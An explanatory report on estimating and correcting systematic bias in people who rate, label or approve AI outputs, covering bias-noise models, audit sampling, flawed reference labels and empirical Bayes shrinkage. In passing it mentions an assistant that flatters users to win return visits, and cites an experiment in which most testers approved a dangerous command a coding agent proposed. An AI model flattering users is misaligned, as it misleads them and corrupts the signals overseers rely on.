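# Correcting systematic bias in human judgements of AI outputs

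## Bias and noise in human judgements of AI

Bias correction is a statistical method for estimating the error a person tends to repeat and allowing for it when interpreting their later judgements. An analyst estimates the error by comparing the person's past judgements with trustworthy answers. Psychologists and survey researchers have long treated people's answers as imperfect measurements of something they can't observe directly. The same approach suits AI work because developers depend on people to train, grade and supervise their systems. In this report, a judge is anyone who labels, rates, compares or approves AI outputs, and an AI judge is a language model that does the same work.

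### Where people judge AI outputs

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed VariErr, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four judges had labelled 500 pairs of statements and written down their reasons. Two months later, the same judges assessed the pooled labels and reasons under blinded conditions.

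In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges compare two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers fine-tune the language model to earn a high predicted reward. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. When they left out the least consistent judges, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

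People also evaluate finished systems. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students compared AI-written answers side by side with real users' answers from an online platform, in random order and without knowing which was which. They said which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would rather endorse.

Developers also use human scores to calibrate AI judges. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) used scores from eight people both to train and to evaluate PRDJudge, an AI judge of code-writing agents. If those eight people shared a bias, PRDJudge could learn it in training, and the evaluation might not reveal it.

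Finally, people review actions that an agent proposes to take. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accept 97% of its permission prompts. This proves little by itself, since most prompts are harmless. But in an experiment described in the same report, the text of one prompt changed partway through a session to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic published the figure in support of its own automated reviewer, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the refusal rate may differ in ordinary work. Still, the result is consistent with a warning from Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, that human overseers can miss an AI system's errors and add errors of their own.

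### Judgement as truth plus bias plus noise

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 100. Write θ for the score an answer deserves and J for the score the judge gives. The simplest useful model is

J = θ + b + ε

where b is the judge's bias, the part of the error that repeats on average over a stated class of items, and ε is noise, the part that varies from item to item and averages zero. The class of items matters. A judge who overrates long answers by 10 points and underrates short ones by 10 has no bias over an even mix of the two, and a bias of 10 over long answers alone.

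The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its own mean, so it measures spread. Its square root, the standard deviation (SD), puts that spread back into the original units. Write σ² for the variance of the noise. The judge's error on one answer is J − θ = b + ε, and its square is

(b + ε)² = b² + 2bε + ε²

Averaged over many answers, the middle term vanishes, because b is constant and ε averages zero. The last term averages σ². Hence

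mean squared error = b² + σ²

A judge with a bias of 10 points and a noise SD of 12 points has a mean squared error of 100 + 144 = 244, or a typical error of about 15.6 points. If an analyst knew the bias exactly and subtracted it, the typical error would still be 12 points.

Averaging reduces the noise term but not the bias. With n judgements whose noise is independent, the mean squared error of their average is b² + σ²/n. For this judge it falls from 244 to 136 with four judgements and to 109 with sixteen, but it never falls below 100. In practice, some of the noise may also remain if a judge scores the same answer repeatedly, because any private reaction to that answer recurs each time. If such reactions account for 80 of the noise variance of 144 and momentary lapses for the other 64, endless rescoring of the same answer still leaves a mean squared error of 180. Averaging over many different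 answers removes both parts of the noise but leaves the bias, so a system's average score from a single judge can look precise and still be 10 points out.

Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) reports that an AI judge repeated its own earlier annotations of 50 research papers more consistently than human judges repeated theirs, but warns that a model may reproduce the same systematic bias on every run. Agreement between people has a similar limit. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.967 between pairs of its nine human judges, but this figure would be the same if one judge added 10 points to every score. The study's measure of absolute agreement, 0.996, is sensitive to differences in severity between judges, but an error shared by all nine would not lower it.

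Test items with an obvious answer are only partly useful for checking judges. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), judges rated the similarity of paired responses from 1 to 5, and some pairs were identical. The judges gave identical pairs the maximum score in all 16 judgements in one round and in 15 of 16 in the next. This is good evidence that they were paying attention, but it can't reveal a judge who rates similarity too generously, because such a judge would also give identical pairs a 5.

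Whether an error counts as bias (b) or noise (ε) also depends on what the analyst records. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions systematically shift a judge's preferences. For example, Anthropic's testers, who gave yes-or-no verdicts, blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Without a record of session length, this predictable error would look like scattered lapses. Change over months is harder to classify. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one judge rated some images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect). The study attributes the differences to the judge becoming more critical. If so, b had changed, but the evidence comes from one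 person and an inspection of examples.

### How much of the error is bias

Bias and noise can be measured directly in geopolitical forecasting, because the right answers eventually become known. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) analysed a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of forecasters answered hundreds of questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The organisers randomly assigned forecasters to a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning or no tutorial, and to work in teams or alone. They also moved the top 2% of forecasters each year, the "superforecasters", into elite teams, so comparisons with this group are not randomised. The main analysis covers yes-or-no questions, with "yes" always meaning a change from the status quo, and uses the forecasts that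 stood 30 days before the answer was known.

The BIN (bias, information, noise) model adds information to bias and noise as a third component. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. With no clues, the right forecast is 0.25. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 0.36, which is bias. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss says 0 or 0.5, and this variation is information because it is correlated with the outcome. If the forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first, the forecast still varies between 0 and 0.5, but the variation is noise. Formally, the event happens when a hidden quantity Z* is above zero, and the forecaster bases the forecast on Z, a reading of Z*. Bias is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*, information is the covariance of Z with Z* (how far the two move together),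 and noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance.

Satopää and colleagues estimated these quantities with Bayesian statistics, which represents knowledge of an unknown number as a spread of more and less plausible values. The prior is the spread before the data are taken into account, and the posterior is the spread afterwards. For a new judge whose work nobody has checked, a sensible prior for her bias centres near zero if most of her colleagues score within ten points of the right answer. If twenty checked scores then averaged 12 points too high, the posterior would be narrower and its centre would move towards 12, but not all the way, because chance can produce part of such a gap. This pull towards the prior is called shrinkage. For the tournament, the researchers chose a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible at the start, so the data determine the posterior.

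They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The benefit of removing one component depends on how much of the others remains, so they averaged that benefit over all six orders in which the three components can be removed. The table gives the share of a group's Brier score that completely removing each component would eliminate.

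| Group of forecasters | No bias | Full information | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 33.0% | 16.0% | 50.3% |
| Untrained teams | 30.4% | 19.2% | 49.8% |
| Trained individuals | 31.0% | 19.6% | 48.7% |
| Trained teams | 16.5% | 26.7% | 55.9% |

Satopää and colleagues round this to half for noise and a quarter each for bias and information. Lower noise also contributed more than lower bias to the gains that forecasters actually made. The tutorial was meant to remove biases, but among individuals it lowered the Brier score by 6.2% through less noise and by 0.8% through less bias. Untrained individuals scored 0.19 and superforecasters 0.08. The part of this difference due to lower noise equalled 23.5% of the untrained individuals' score, compared with 15.0% for lower bias and 8.1% for better information.

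These figures do not show how much correcting individual judges could achieve. The model assigns one bias to each group, so if one forecaster always runs high and another always runs low, their biases cancel in the group mean and the difference between them counts as noise, meaning variation unrelated to the outcome. The "noise" half therefore probably contains some error that repeats within a person, which judge-by-judge correction targets. Overconfidence also counts as noise by definition. The ranking is not universal either. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied BIN to language models trained with different scoring rules as rewards. The model trained on the Brier score gained little from lower noise, and two others became noisier. The parts in that study add up to the improvement implied by the fitted BIN model, which differed from the observed improvement by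 roughly one to two percentage points of the untrained model's score.

### What else a label contains

With labels there is often no later event to supply θ. Chew and colleagues split a label's error into the difficulty of the item, which affects every judge, a stable tendency of the judge, which corresponds to b, and situational noise such as fatigue or distraction. They then allow for something that J = θ + b + ε leaves out: judge i may have a truth of her own for item j,

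θᵢⱼ = θⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where θⱼ is the shared reading of the item and δᵢⱼ is her stable departure from it.

On VariErr, whether errors varied mainly by item or by judge depended on the choice of θ. When Chew and colleagues took the consensus label as the truth, errors varied mostly by item (an SD of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) and less by judge (0.30) or labelling round (0.22). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, but the researchers used the pattern of annotations to decide which items were ambiguous, so some of that association is built in. When they instead counted an error only where judges later rejected their own label and reasoning, errors varied mostly by judge (1.19) and hardly at all by item (0.05).

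A further analysis covered 7,710 verdicts in which the judges accepted or rejected labels, accepting about 90% overall. Variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairings of judge and labeller, and 0.02 between labellers. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared truth, which seems too strong. By their own account, individual truths would produce labeller and pairing variances far above the item variance, but here both are well below it. The largest variance reflects how strict each judge was, which could just as well be ordinary bias. With four judges, any estimate of how judges differ is also fragile.

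### Bias and legitimate disagreement

The distinction matters because correction treats δ and b alike. Suppose a judge rates the harmfulness of medical advice 15 points above the panel average, with 5 points coming from a habit of using the top of the scale and 10 from a considered view that such advice should come from a doctor. An analyst who takes the panel average as θ will measure a "bias" of 15 and subtract all of it, removing the judge's view from the data along with the habit. Collecting more scores of the same kind will not separate the two, because both recur across the judge's scores.

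Asking judges to review their own work can help distinguish mistakes from real disagreements. Chew and colleagues give the example of two people checking remarks for offensiveness. One finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and the other does not, and both stand by their answers on review, so there is no error to correct. With "Whatever you say, boss", both believe that sarcasm is offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it. That person is wrong by their own standard, so correcting their answer does not override their view. Self-review can miss errors, because a judge may repeat a mistake the second time.

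People sometimes give answers that reflect no view they hold. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not hold, and gave different ones when asked again months later. In the two feedback datasets, such answers leaned in one direction instead of cancelling out, and removing the least consistent judges moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. That shift alone does not show that the remaining ratings are better, because the filter may also have removed people whose values differed from the majority's.

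A consistent judge may still be answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and each may apply that meaning consistently. Their scores would then differ by stable amounts, as biased scores do, but because the question is ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues would clarify the instructions before correcting the scores.

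## Collecting evidence of a judge's errors

To estimate b, an analyst needs audited items, which have both the judge's verdict and a reference label (an answer the analyst treats as correct). *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers on biased training labels often acknowledge the bias but rarely measure it. One reason is that trustworthy reference labels are hard to get.

### Where reference labels come from

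An expert panel can supply reference labels if its members have more time or better information than the judge had. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias*, give the example of a company that checks its recruiters' hurried decisions against those of senior recruiters who assess candidates without a deadline. They advise against using the combined answers of the people under assessment as the reference, because it would reproduce any stereotype that most of them hold. Panels are expensive, and they apply their employer's standards. Dong and colleagues accept the employer's standards because the labels are meant to describe the people the company wants to hire, so a judge's "bias" here means how far her decisions depart from company policy.

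Developers can also build items whose answers they know. A programmer who inserts a fault into working code knows that the result is wrong, and Anthropic knew that the command it substituted in its permission experiment was dangerous. Such items are easy to make in large numbers, but a judge may catch planted faults at a different rate from natural ones. If the planted faults are cruder than those a coding agent produces, the audit will overstate how many real faults she catches.

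Later outcomes, such as the events in the forecasting tournament, take time to arrive and may measure the wrong thing. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) discusses promotions as a stand-in for job skill. Managers decide who gets promoted, so promotions also reflect their biases. A developer who checked helpfulness ratings against whether users came back would have a similar problem, because people may also come back to an assistant that flatters them.

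Re-review is often the easiest way to collect evidence of errors, since the judge or a colleague only has to look at the output again. A colleague may catch mistakes that the judge would repeat, but the colleague has her own bias and may go along with the original verdict if she can see it.

### When the reference is wrong

Some tasks have no single correct answer to recover. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* names radiology and the detection of misinformation as fields that often lack a unique gold standard. Even where one answer is correct, the reference label can miss it. Write R for the reference label, r for its bias and η for its noise, so that R = θ + r + η. The analyst observes

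J − R = (b − r) + (ε − η)

and the average of this difference estimates b − r instead of b. Suppose a panel scores answers 4 points too low and a judge scores them correctly on average. The audit will give her a bias of +4, and an analyst who subtracts 4 from her later scores will make them 4 points too low. If she and the panel share the same error, b − r is zero and she appears unbiased.

This problem affects comparisons between judges less. If the same panel checks two judges on the same class of items, r cancels in the difference between their estimated biases. The noise η averages out, but the analyst needs a larger audit for the same precision.

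When verdicts are yes-or-no and bad outputs are rare, even a small error rate in the reference labels can badly distort a judge's record. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad and a judge classifies every output correctly. The reference labels miss 10 of the bad outputs and wrongly mark 18 of the 900 acceptable ones as bad. The analyst then counts 108 bad outputs, of which the judge flagged 90. This puts the judge's sensitivity (the share of bad outputs she flags) at 83%, when it is actually 100%. If half the outputs were bad and the reference labels had the same error rates, her measured sensitivity would be 98%.

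### Choosing which judgements to audit

The simplest audit draws items at random from the judge's ordinary work. It estimates her average bias over that work, but it can include very few of the kind of items that matter most. If 2% of outputs are bad, a random audit of 500 will contain about ten bad ones.

Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the items into groups, for instance by difficulty, and drawing a set number from each. The analyst must then undo the unequal sampling. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) gives the standard method, which is to weight each audited item by 1/ρ, where ρ is the probability that the item entered the audit. Suppose a judge has scored 800 easy answers and 200 hard ones, and an analyst audits 20 of each. Her scores are on average 2 points too high on the easy answers and 12 points too high on the hard ones.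 The plain average of the 40 errors is 7. The weights are 40 for an easy answer and 10 for a hard one, which give

(20 × 40 × 2 + 20 × 10 × 12) / 1,000 = 4

and 4 points is her average error over the whole workload.

Sampling equal numbers of hard and easy answers gives a better estimate of the bias on hard answers, but can slightly worsen the estimate of the overall bias. With a noise SD of 12 points, the stratified audit estimates the overall bias with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 2.2 points, compared with 2.0 for 40 answers drawn at random. For the bias on hard answers, the standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 4.2 for a random audit containing the expected eight hard answers. An analyst who plans to correct hard and easy answers separately should stratify.

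The weights are valid only if the analyst knows ρ, every item has some chance of selection, and selection does not depend on the true answer among items with the same recorded information. The analyst may audit every output the judge flagged and one in twenty of the rest, because the judge's verdict is recorded. Auditing only the outputs that users complain about violates the last condition, because users are more likely to complain when the judge was wrong.

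The judge should not know which items are under audit. If she can recognise them, she may take more care with them, and the audit will miss the errors she makes in ordinary work. The audited items should also be spread through her working day. Anthropic's testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, so an audit of the first ten minutes would have overstated their performance. The panel should label each item without seeing the judge's verdict, because a panel that leans towards her answer will understate her bias.

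### Outcomes seen only for approved items

Later outcomes often exist only for the items that somebody approved, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied it among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges see an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain, which they may override. Records show whether released defendants miss a court date or are arrested again. Defendants in jail can't do either, so nobody learns whether detaining them was a mistake.

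Angelova and colleagues compared each bail judge's misconduct rate among released defendants with the rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants. Matching the release rates separates skill at predicting misconduct from a preference for leniency. But the algorithm would have freed some people whom the bail judge detained, and their outcomes are missing. If an analyst uses only the released defendants with low enough scores, the comparison becomes

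measured difference = true difference + (average risk of all defendants below the score cutoff − average risk of the released ones)

If bail judges detain the riskier people among those with the same score, the term in brackets is positive. The algorithm then looks safer than it is, and the judges look worse by comparison.

Without further information, the missing outcomes make it nearly impossible to tell how many judges do worse than an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found that the share of bail judges who did could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, when they assumed first that no detained defendant would have offended or missed court if released, and then that all of them would have.

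They narrowed this range by comparing strict and lenient bail judges, who faced similar defendants because cases were assigned roughly at random. Lenient bail judges release the kind of people strict ones detain, so the researchers could see how such people behave when released. For each of a range of risk scores, they took the defendants below that score, compared misconduct rates across bail judges, and extrapolated to the rate they would expect if all of those defendants went free. On these estimates, 90% of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, which the average alone doesn't show.

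The result depends on the extrapolation, although linear and more flexible versions gave similar answers, as did one that went only as far as the most lenient bail judge. It also depends on misconduct being the right test. The law allowed these bail judges to consider only misconduct, whereas a code reviewer may reasonably reject a change that works but would be hard to maintain.

The same gap appears when people approve an AI system's actions. Suppose a reviewer approves 800 of 1,000 changes that a coding agent proposes, and 40 of those later fail. Nobody runs the 200 she rejected, so her sensitivity, the share of bad changes she caught, could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the 200 would have failed, to 83% (200 of 240), if all of them would have. Unlike courts, developers can test the rejected cases, by running them in an isolated environment. If 20 out of a random 50 rejected changes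 fail there, about 80 of the 200 were bad, and she caught about 80 of 120 bad changes, a sensitivity of 67%. This works only if the test environment exposes the failures that would occur in real use.

### Comparing judges who score different items

Because reference labels are scarce, analysts also learn about judges by comparing them with one another. When judges 1 and 2 score the same output, its true quality θ cancels from the difference between their scores, leaving b₁ − b₂ plus noise. Averaging this difference over many outputs shows how much more severe one judge is than the other.

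In a fully crossed design, every judge scores every item. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this design in an experiment on when teams should have access to a language model. Four experts scored product ideas from 148 three-person teams, mostly on scales from 1 to 7, without knowing which team or experimental condition an idea came from. The experts' average scores differed from the group's average by −1.37, −0.24, 0.67 and 0.94 points. Because each team's score was the average of all four experts' scores, these differences in severity affected every team equally and cancelled out when teams were compared.

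With one expert per team, differences in the experts' harshness would not have cancelled out. The harshest expert would have scored a team 2.31 points lower than the most generous one would have. The experiment's main finding was a difference of 0.36 points between teams that had the model while searching for ideas and teams that had it while choosing among them. Randomly assigning experts to teams would have prevented a systematic error in that comparison but added a lot of noise.

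Crossing removes only the differences between judges that are constant across items. One of the four experts saw almost no difference between ideas from teams with early access and ideas from teams without AI (0.12 standard deviations), while the harshest saw a large one (0.88). Fixed differences in severity can't produce that pattern, because they shift the scores of both groups equally. Overlap also can't reveal an error common to all the judges, because the error cancels when their scores are compared.

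Scoring everything four times is expensive, so most projects give each judge a different subset. The judges' severities can still be compared if chains of shared items link them. If Ana and Ben share some items, and Ben and Carla share others, the analyst can estimate Ana's severity relative to Carla's by adding the two differences. Error accumulates with each link. With a noise SD of 12 points and 32 shared items per link, one link has a standard error of 3 points and a chain of four links has a standard error of 6. A better design gives all judges a small common set, or rotates the pairings so that a short chain connects any two judges.

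If two groups of judges share no items, even indirectly, overlap reveals nothing about their relative severity. Suppose one group's scores average 70 and the other's average 60. The second group may be 10 points harsher, or its items may be 10 points worse. Both explanations fit every score equally well, because for any number k

θ + b = (θ + k) + (b − k)

and the analyst can choose a different k for each group. Statistical software may still print a severity for every judge, but only because it has added an assumption, such as an average severity of zero within each group.

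Reference labels for both sets of outputs would show whether a difference in scores comes from the judges or the outputs. Randomly assigning outputs to judges would also help, because it makes the two sets equally good on average, but it takes more judgements than having both judges score the same outputs. Suppose the true quality of outputs has an SD of 20 points and judges' noise has an SD of 12. If two judges each score 200 different outputs, drawn at random, we can estimate the difference in their severity with a standard error of about 2.3 points. If they score the same outputs, they need only 54 for the same precision, which takes 108 judgements instead of 400.

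### How many items to audit

The number of audited items a judge needs depends on how noisy she is and on how much judges differ. If biases barely vary from one judge to another, the group's average is already a good guess for each of them, and it takes a long individual record to improve on it. Let w be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the analyst wants to place on a judge's own record, with the rest going to the group's average. The empirical Bayes estimator then requires

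n = (σ²/τ²) × w/(1 − w)

audited items per judge, where σ² is the noise variance and τ² is the between-judge variance, meaning the variance of true biases across judges. With a noise SD of 12 points and true biases that have an SD of about 5.7 points, σ²/τ² is 144/32 = 4.5. A weight of 0.8 then takes

n = 4.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 18

audited items. A weight of 0.5 takes five items and a weight of 0.9 takes 41, so the last gains in weight are the most expensive.

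Noise in the reference labels adds to σ². If the panel's labels have a noise SD of 6 points, the variance of J − R rises from 144 to 180, and the audit grows from 18 items to 23. An analyst who wants separate corrections for long and short answers needs enough audited items of each kind, with each number calculated from the variances for that kind.

The experts in the study by Huang and colleagues would need far fewer items. The researchers estimated a residual variance of 0.629 and a variance between experts of 1.089, a ratio of 0.58, so three ideas per expert would be enough for a weight of 0.8. The estimate of the variance between experts is rough because there were only four of them, but seven ideas would still be enough if the true variance were a third as large. These figures are for severity relative to the other experts, which is easier to measure than bias against the truth.

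### Using reference labels for different items

Dong and colleagues propose a method for cases where the available reference labels belong to items that the judge never saw. They define bias as a gap between two groups in the true positive rate, the share of deserving cases that a judge approves. A judge who approves 70% of qualified women and 95% of qualified men has a gap of 25 percentage points. The groups in their study are demographic, but the calculation would work equally well for long and short answers.

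The method trains a separate model on each judge's past decisions to predict that judge's decisions from an item's recorded features. To remove bias that training introduced, the analyst then adjusts the model's approval thresholds in each group so that the ratio of recall to precision equals a chosen value c. Recall is the share of the judge's approvals that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's approvals that the judge also made. Their ratio equals the model's number of approvals divided by the judge's, so setting c to 1 makes the model approve as many items from each group as the judge did. The model then predicts the judge's decisions on the items with reference labels, and the analyst measures the gap in those predictions and divides it by c.

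Dong and colleagues prove that this recovers the judge's true gap if the model has the correct mathematical form and the judge's items come from the same distribution as the reference items. The proof relies on the model's prediction adding no information about the right answer once the judge's decision is known. That is plausible if her decisions depend only on the recorded features, but random lapses can make it false. Suppose 30 of 100 long answers are acceptable, and a judge approves a random 21 of those and a random 7 of the other 70. A model with c = 1 must approve 28 answers. If the features clearly separate good answers from bad, it will choose all 28 from the acceptable ones, because the judge was more likely to approve those. The model's true positive rate is then 93%, while the judge's is 70%.

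The researchers tested the method on four public datasets, covering income, credit default, promotion and hospital readmission. The features of each case were real, but the researchers simulated the reference labels and the decisions of ten people, who approved 95% of deserving men and between about 50% and 90% of deserving women. In some simulations the ten people held women to a higher standard, and in others they also ranked the women wrongly. The method used a different type of model from the one that generated the data, so its assumption about mathematical form did not hold.

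They compared it with three alternatives. The simplest takes the difference in approval rates between the groups and needs no reference labels. Another trains a model on the reference labels to predict the right answers for the items each person decided. The third, Confident Learning, pools all the labels and infers which are wrong, assuming that errors are random within each class. The table averages the published errors over the datasets, both kinds of bias, and two settings for the share of cases that deserved approval (20% and 30%).

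| Method | Average error, 100 reference labels per group | Average error, 400 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues' method | 8.3 points | 5.3 points |
| Model trained on reference labels | 13.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Difference in approval rates | 17.4 points | 17.5 points |
| Confident Learning | 22.6 points | 22.6 points |

The new method had a lower error than the model trained on reference labels in 62 of the 64 settings, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. It does better because each person has made enough past decisions for a model to learn them well, while a few hundred reference labels are often too few to teach a model the right answers.

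The method's errors are still large when it is used to judge individuals. In the simulations with a higher bar for women, the ten true gaps were evenly spaced from 5 to 41 points. An analyst who knew the average gap of 23 points and assigned it to everyone would have been off by 10 points on average. The method was off by 8.7 points with 100 reference labels per group and by 5.5 with 400. The simulated decisions about women also followed formulas, without the random lapses that would be hardest for the method to handle. The researchers did not test the method on real people's decisions.

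If a developer can still reach the judges, it is simpler to mix the reference items into their ordinary work and compare the answers directly. Dong and colleagues' method is more useful for old datasets whose judges can no longer label anything new.

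## Estimating each judge's bias with empirical Bayes

The simplest estimate of a judge's bias is her mean error, which is her score minus the reference label, averaged over n audited items. But when an analyst ranks several judges by mean error, the ones at either end usually look more biased than they are.

Suppose six reviewers score AI answers from 0 to 100, all with a true bias of +2 points and noise with an SD of 12 points. After nine audited items, each reviewer's mean error has a standard error of 12/√9 = 4 points. On average, the highest of the six mean errors will be about +7 and the lowest about −3. A manager might then retrain two reviewers whose true bias is the same as their colleagues'.

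When judges' true biases differ, the judge with the highest mean error tends to have a high bias and noise that happened to push her scores up. In a second audit she would have the same bias but new noise, so her mean error would probably fall.

### Separating real differences from chance

Write d̄ for a judge's mean error. It equals her bias b plus the average of n noise terms, and that average has variance σ²/n, known as the sampling variance. If noise is unrelated to bias, the two variances add up across judges:

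variance of d̄ = τ² + σ²/n

The analyst can calculate the left side from the mean errors, and can estimate σ² from how much each judge's errors vary around her own mean. Subtraction then gives the between-judge variance:

τ² = variance of d̄ − σ²/n

Bayes' rule combines this with each judge's record. Assume that true biases follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance τ², and that a judge's mean error follows a normal distribution around her true bias. The best estimate of b is then an average of μ and d̄, each weighted by the reciprocal of its variance:

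estimate of b = (μ/τ² + d̄ × n/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

This simplifies to

estimate of b = μ + w(d̄ − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

and the posterior variance, which measures the remaining uncertainty about b, is w × σ²/n. The weight w is the fraction of the variance in mean errors that comes from real differences between judges. The audit-size formula in the previous section is the same equation solved for n.

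The method is "empirical" because the analyst estimates μ and τ² from the judges' own records instead of choosing them beforehand. *Empirical Bayes Methods* (Gu and Walters, 2022) describes three steps: estimate each unit separately, use all the estimates to estimate the distribution of the true values, and use that distribution as the prior for each unit. It also notes that the formula gives the most accurate linear prediction of b even if the biases are not normally distributed. A 95% range for one judge's bias does assume a normal distribution.

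### A worked example with six reviewers

Six reviewers each have nine audited items and a noise SD of 12. Their mean errors are +12, +6, +4, 0, −2 and −8, which average μ = 2. The deviations from μ are 10, 4, 2, −2, −4 and −10, whose squares sum to 240. Dividing by 5 (one less than the number of reviewers, because the analyst estimated μ from the same data) gives an observed variance of 48. The sampling variance is 144/9 = 16. So τ² = 48 − 16 = 32 and w = 32/48 = 2/3, which means each estimate keeps two-thirds of the reviewer's distance from the average.

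| Reviewer | Mean error | Empirical Bayes (w = 2/3) | James–Stein (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +12 | +8.67 | +10.0 |
| B | +6 | +4.67 | +5.2 |
| C | +4 | +3.33 | +3.6 |
| D | 0 | +0.67 | +0.4 |
| E | −2 | −0.67 | −1.2 |
| F | −8 | −4.67 | −6.0 |

Reviewer A's estimated bias falls from 12 to 8.67. Her posterior variance is 2/3 × 16 = 10.67, an SD of 3.3 points, so her bias probably lies between about 2 and 15. Reviewer D's errors averaged zero, but her estimated bias is slightly positive because most of her colleagues score too high and nine items are weak evidence that she is different.

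The last column uses a rule that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, in the version that shrinks towards the group's average. With k judges and a sum of squared deviations S, its weight is

w = 1 − (k − 3)(σ²/n)/S = 1 − 3 × 16/240 = 0.8

The subtraction method has the same form, with k − 1 in place of k − 3, which gives 1 − 5 × 16/240 = 2/3. S/(k − 1) is an unbiased estimate of τ² + σ²/n, but the weight depends on the reciprocal of that quantity. The reciprocal of the estimate rises more when S is low by chance than it falls when S is high by the same amount. The subtraction method therefore shrinks too much on average, and using k − 3 corrects this exactly. With 100 judges the constants are 99 and 97, so the two methods give nearly the same weight.

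With six judges, the choice between the subtraction method and James–Stein changes reviewer A's estimate by 1.33 points but has little effect on average accuracy. If the true τ² is 32 and the analyst replaces any negative weight with zero, the expected squared error per judge is 13.2 with the subtraction method and 13.1 with James–Stein. It is 16 for the raw mean errors, and would be 10.7 if the analyst knew μ and τ² exactly.

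### What the theorem guarantees

James and Stein proved that their rule has a lower expected total squared error than the raw means, whatever the true values are. When the rule shrinks towards the group's average, this result requires at least four judges, whose mean errors must be independent and normally distributed with equal, known sampling variance. The true biases don't have to be normally distributed or similar to one another. If they are very different, S is large and the rule hardly shrinks the means.

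The guarantee covers the total over the group. Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, stress that the improvement need not hold for any particular quantity in the set. For a judge with true bias b and a fixed weight w, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)²(b − μ)²

In the example, the shrunken estimate's expected squared error is 7.1 for a judge whose bias equals the average, less than half the raw mean's 16. It exceeds 16 for any judge whose bias is more than 8.9 points from the average, which would be about 11% of judges if biases are normally distributed. For a judge with a true bias of +17, it is 32. On average, the shrunken estimate would put her bias 5 points too low, while her raw mean error would estimate it correctly.

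A simulation in the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* produced the same pattern. It had ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4.00, each measured with a noise SD of 1. Over 1,000 runs, James–Stein lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. It improved the estimates of the nine ordinary values but raised the squared error for the outlier from 1.08 to 2.04.

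This is awkward when auditing judges, because the outliers are often the people the audit is meant to find. One compromise, the limited translation estimator, caps how far shrinkage can move an estimate from the raw mean. If the cap is one standard error (4 points here) and w is 2/3, the cap affects only judges whose mean errors are more than 12 points from the average, and none of the six reviewers is that far from it.

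### Baseball players and people rating AI

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the rule on 18 major-league baseball players. They used each player's batting average over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. The total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones, on a scale that makes the noise about equal for every player. The shrunken prediction was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

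The gain was large because 45 at-bats are too few to measure a hitter's ability well. Efron and Morris estimated that chance accounted for 79% of the variance between players, so the rule kept only 21% of each player's distance from the average. In the six-reviewer example, chance accounts for a third of the variance, so the expected gain is much smaller.

Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente because they knew from his earlier seasons that he was exceptional. He started with .400, the rule predicted .290, and he finished with .346, so shrinkage made his estimate slightly worse. A limited translation estimator came closer, predicting .351. But it did worse for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316. It predicted .218 for him, while full shrinkage predicted .244. An analyst who has only the audit can't tell whether a judge with an extreme result is really unusual, like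 Clemente, or got that result mostly by chance, like Munson.

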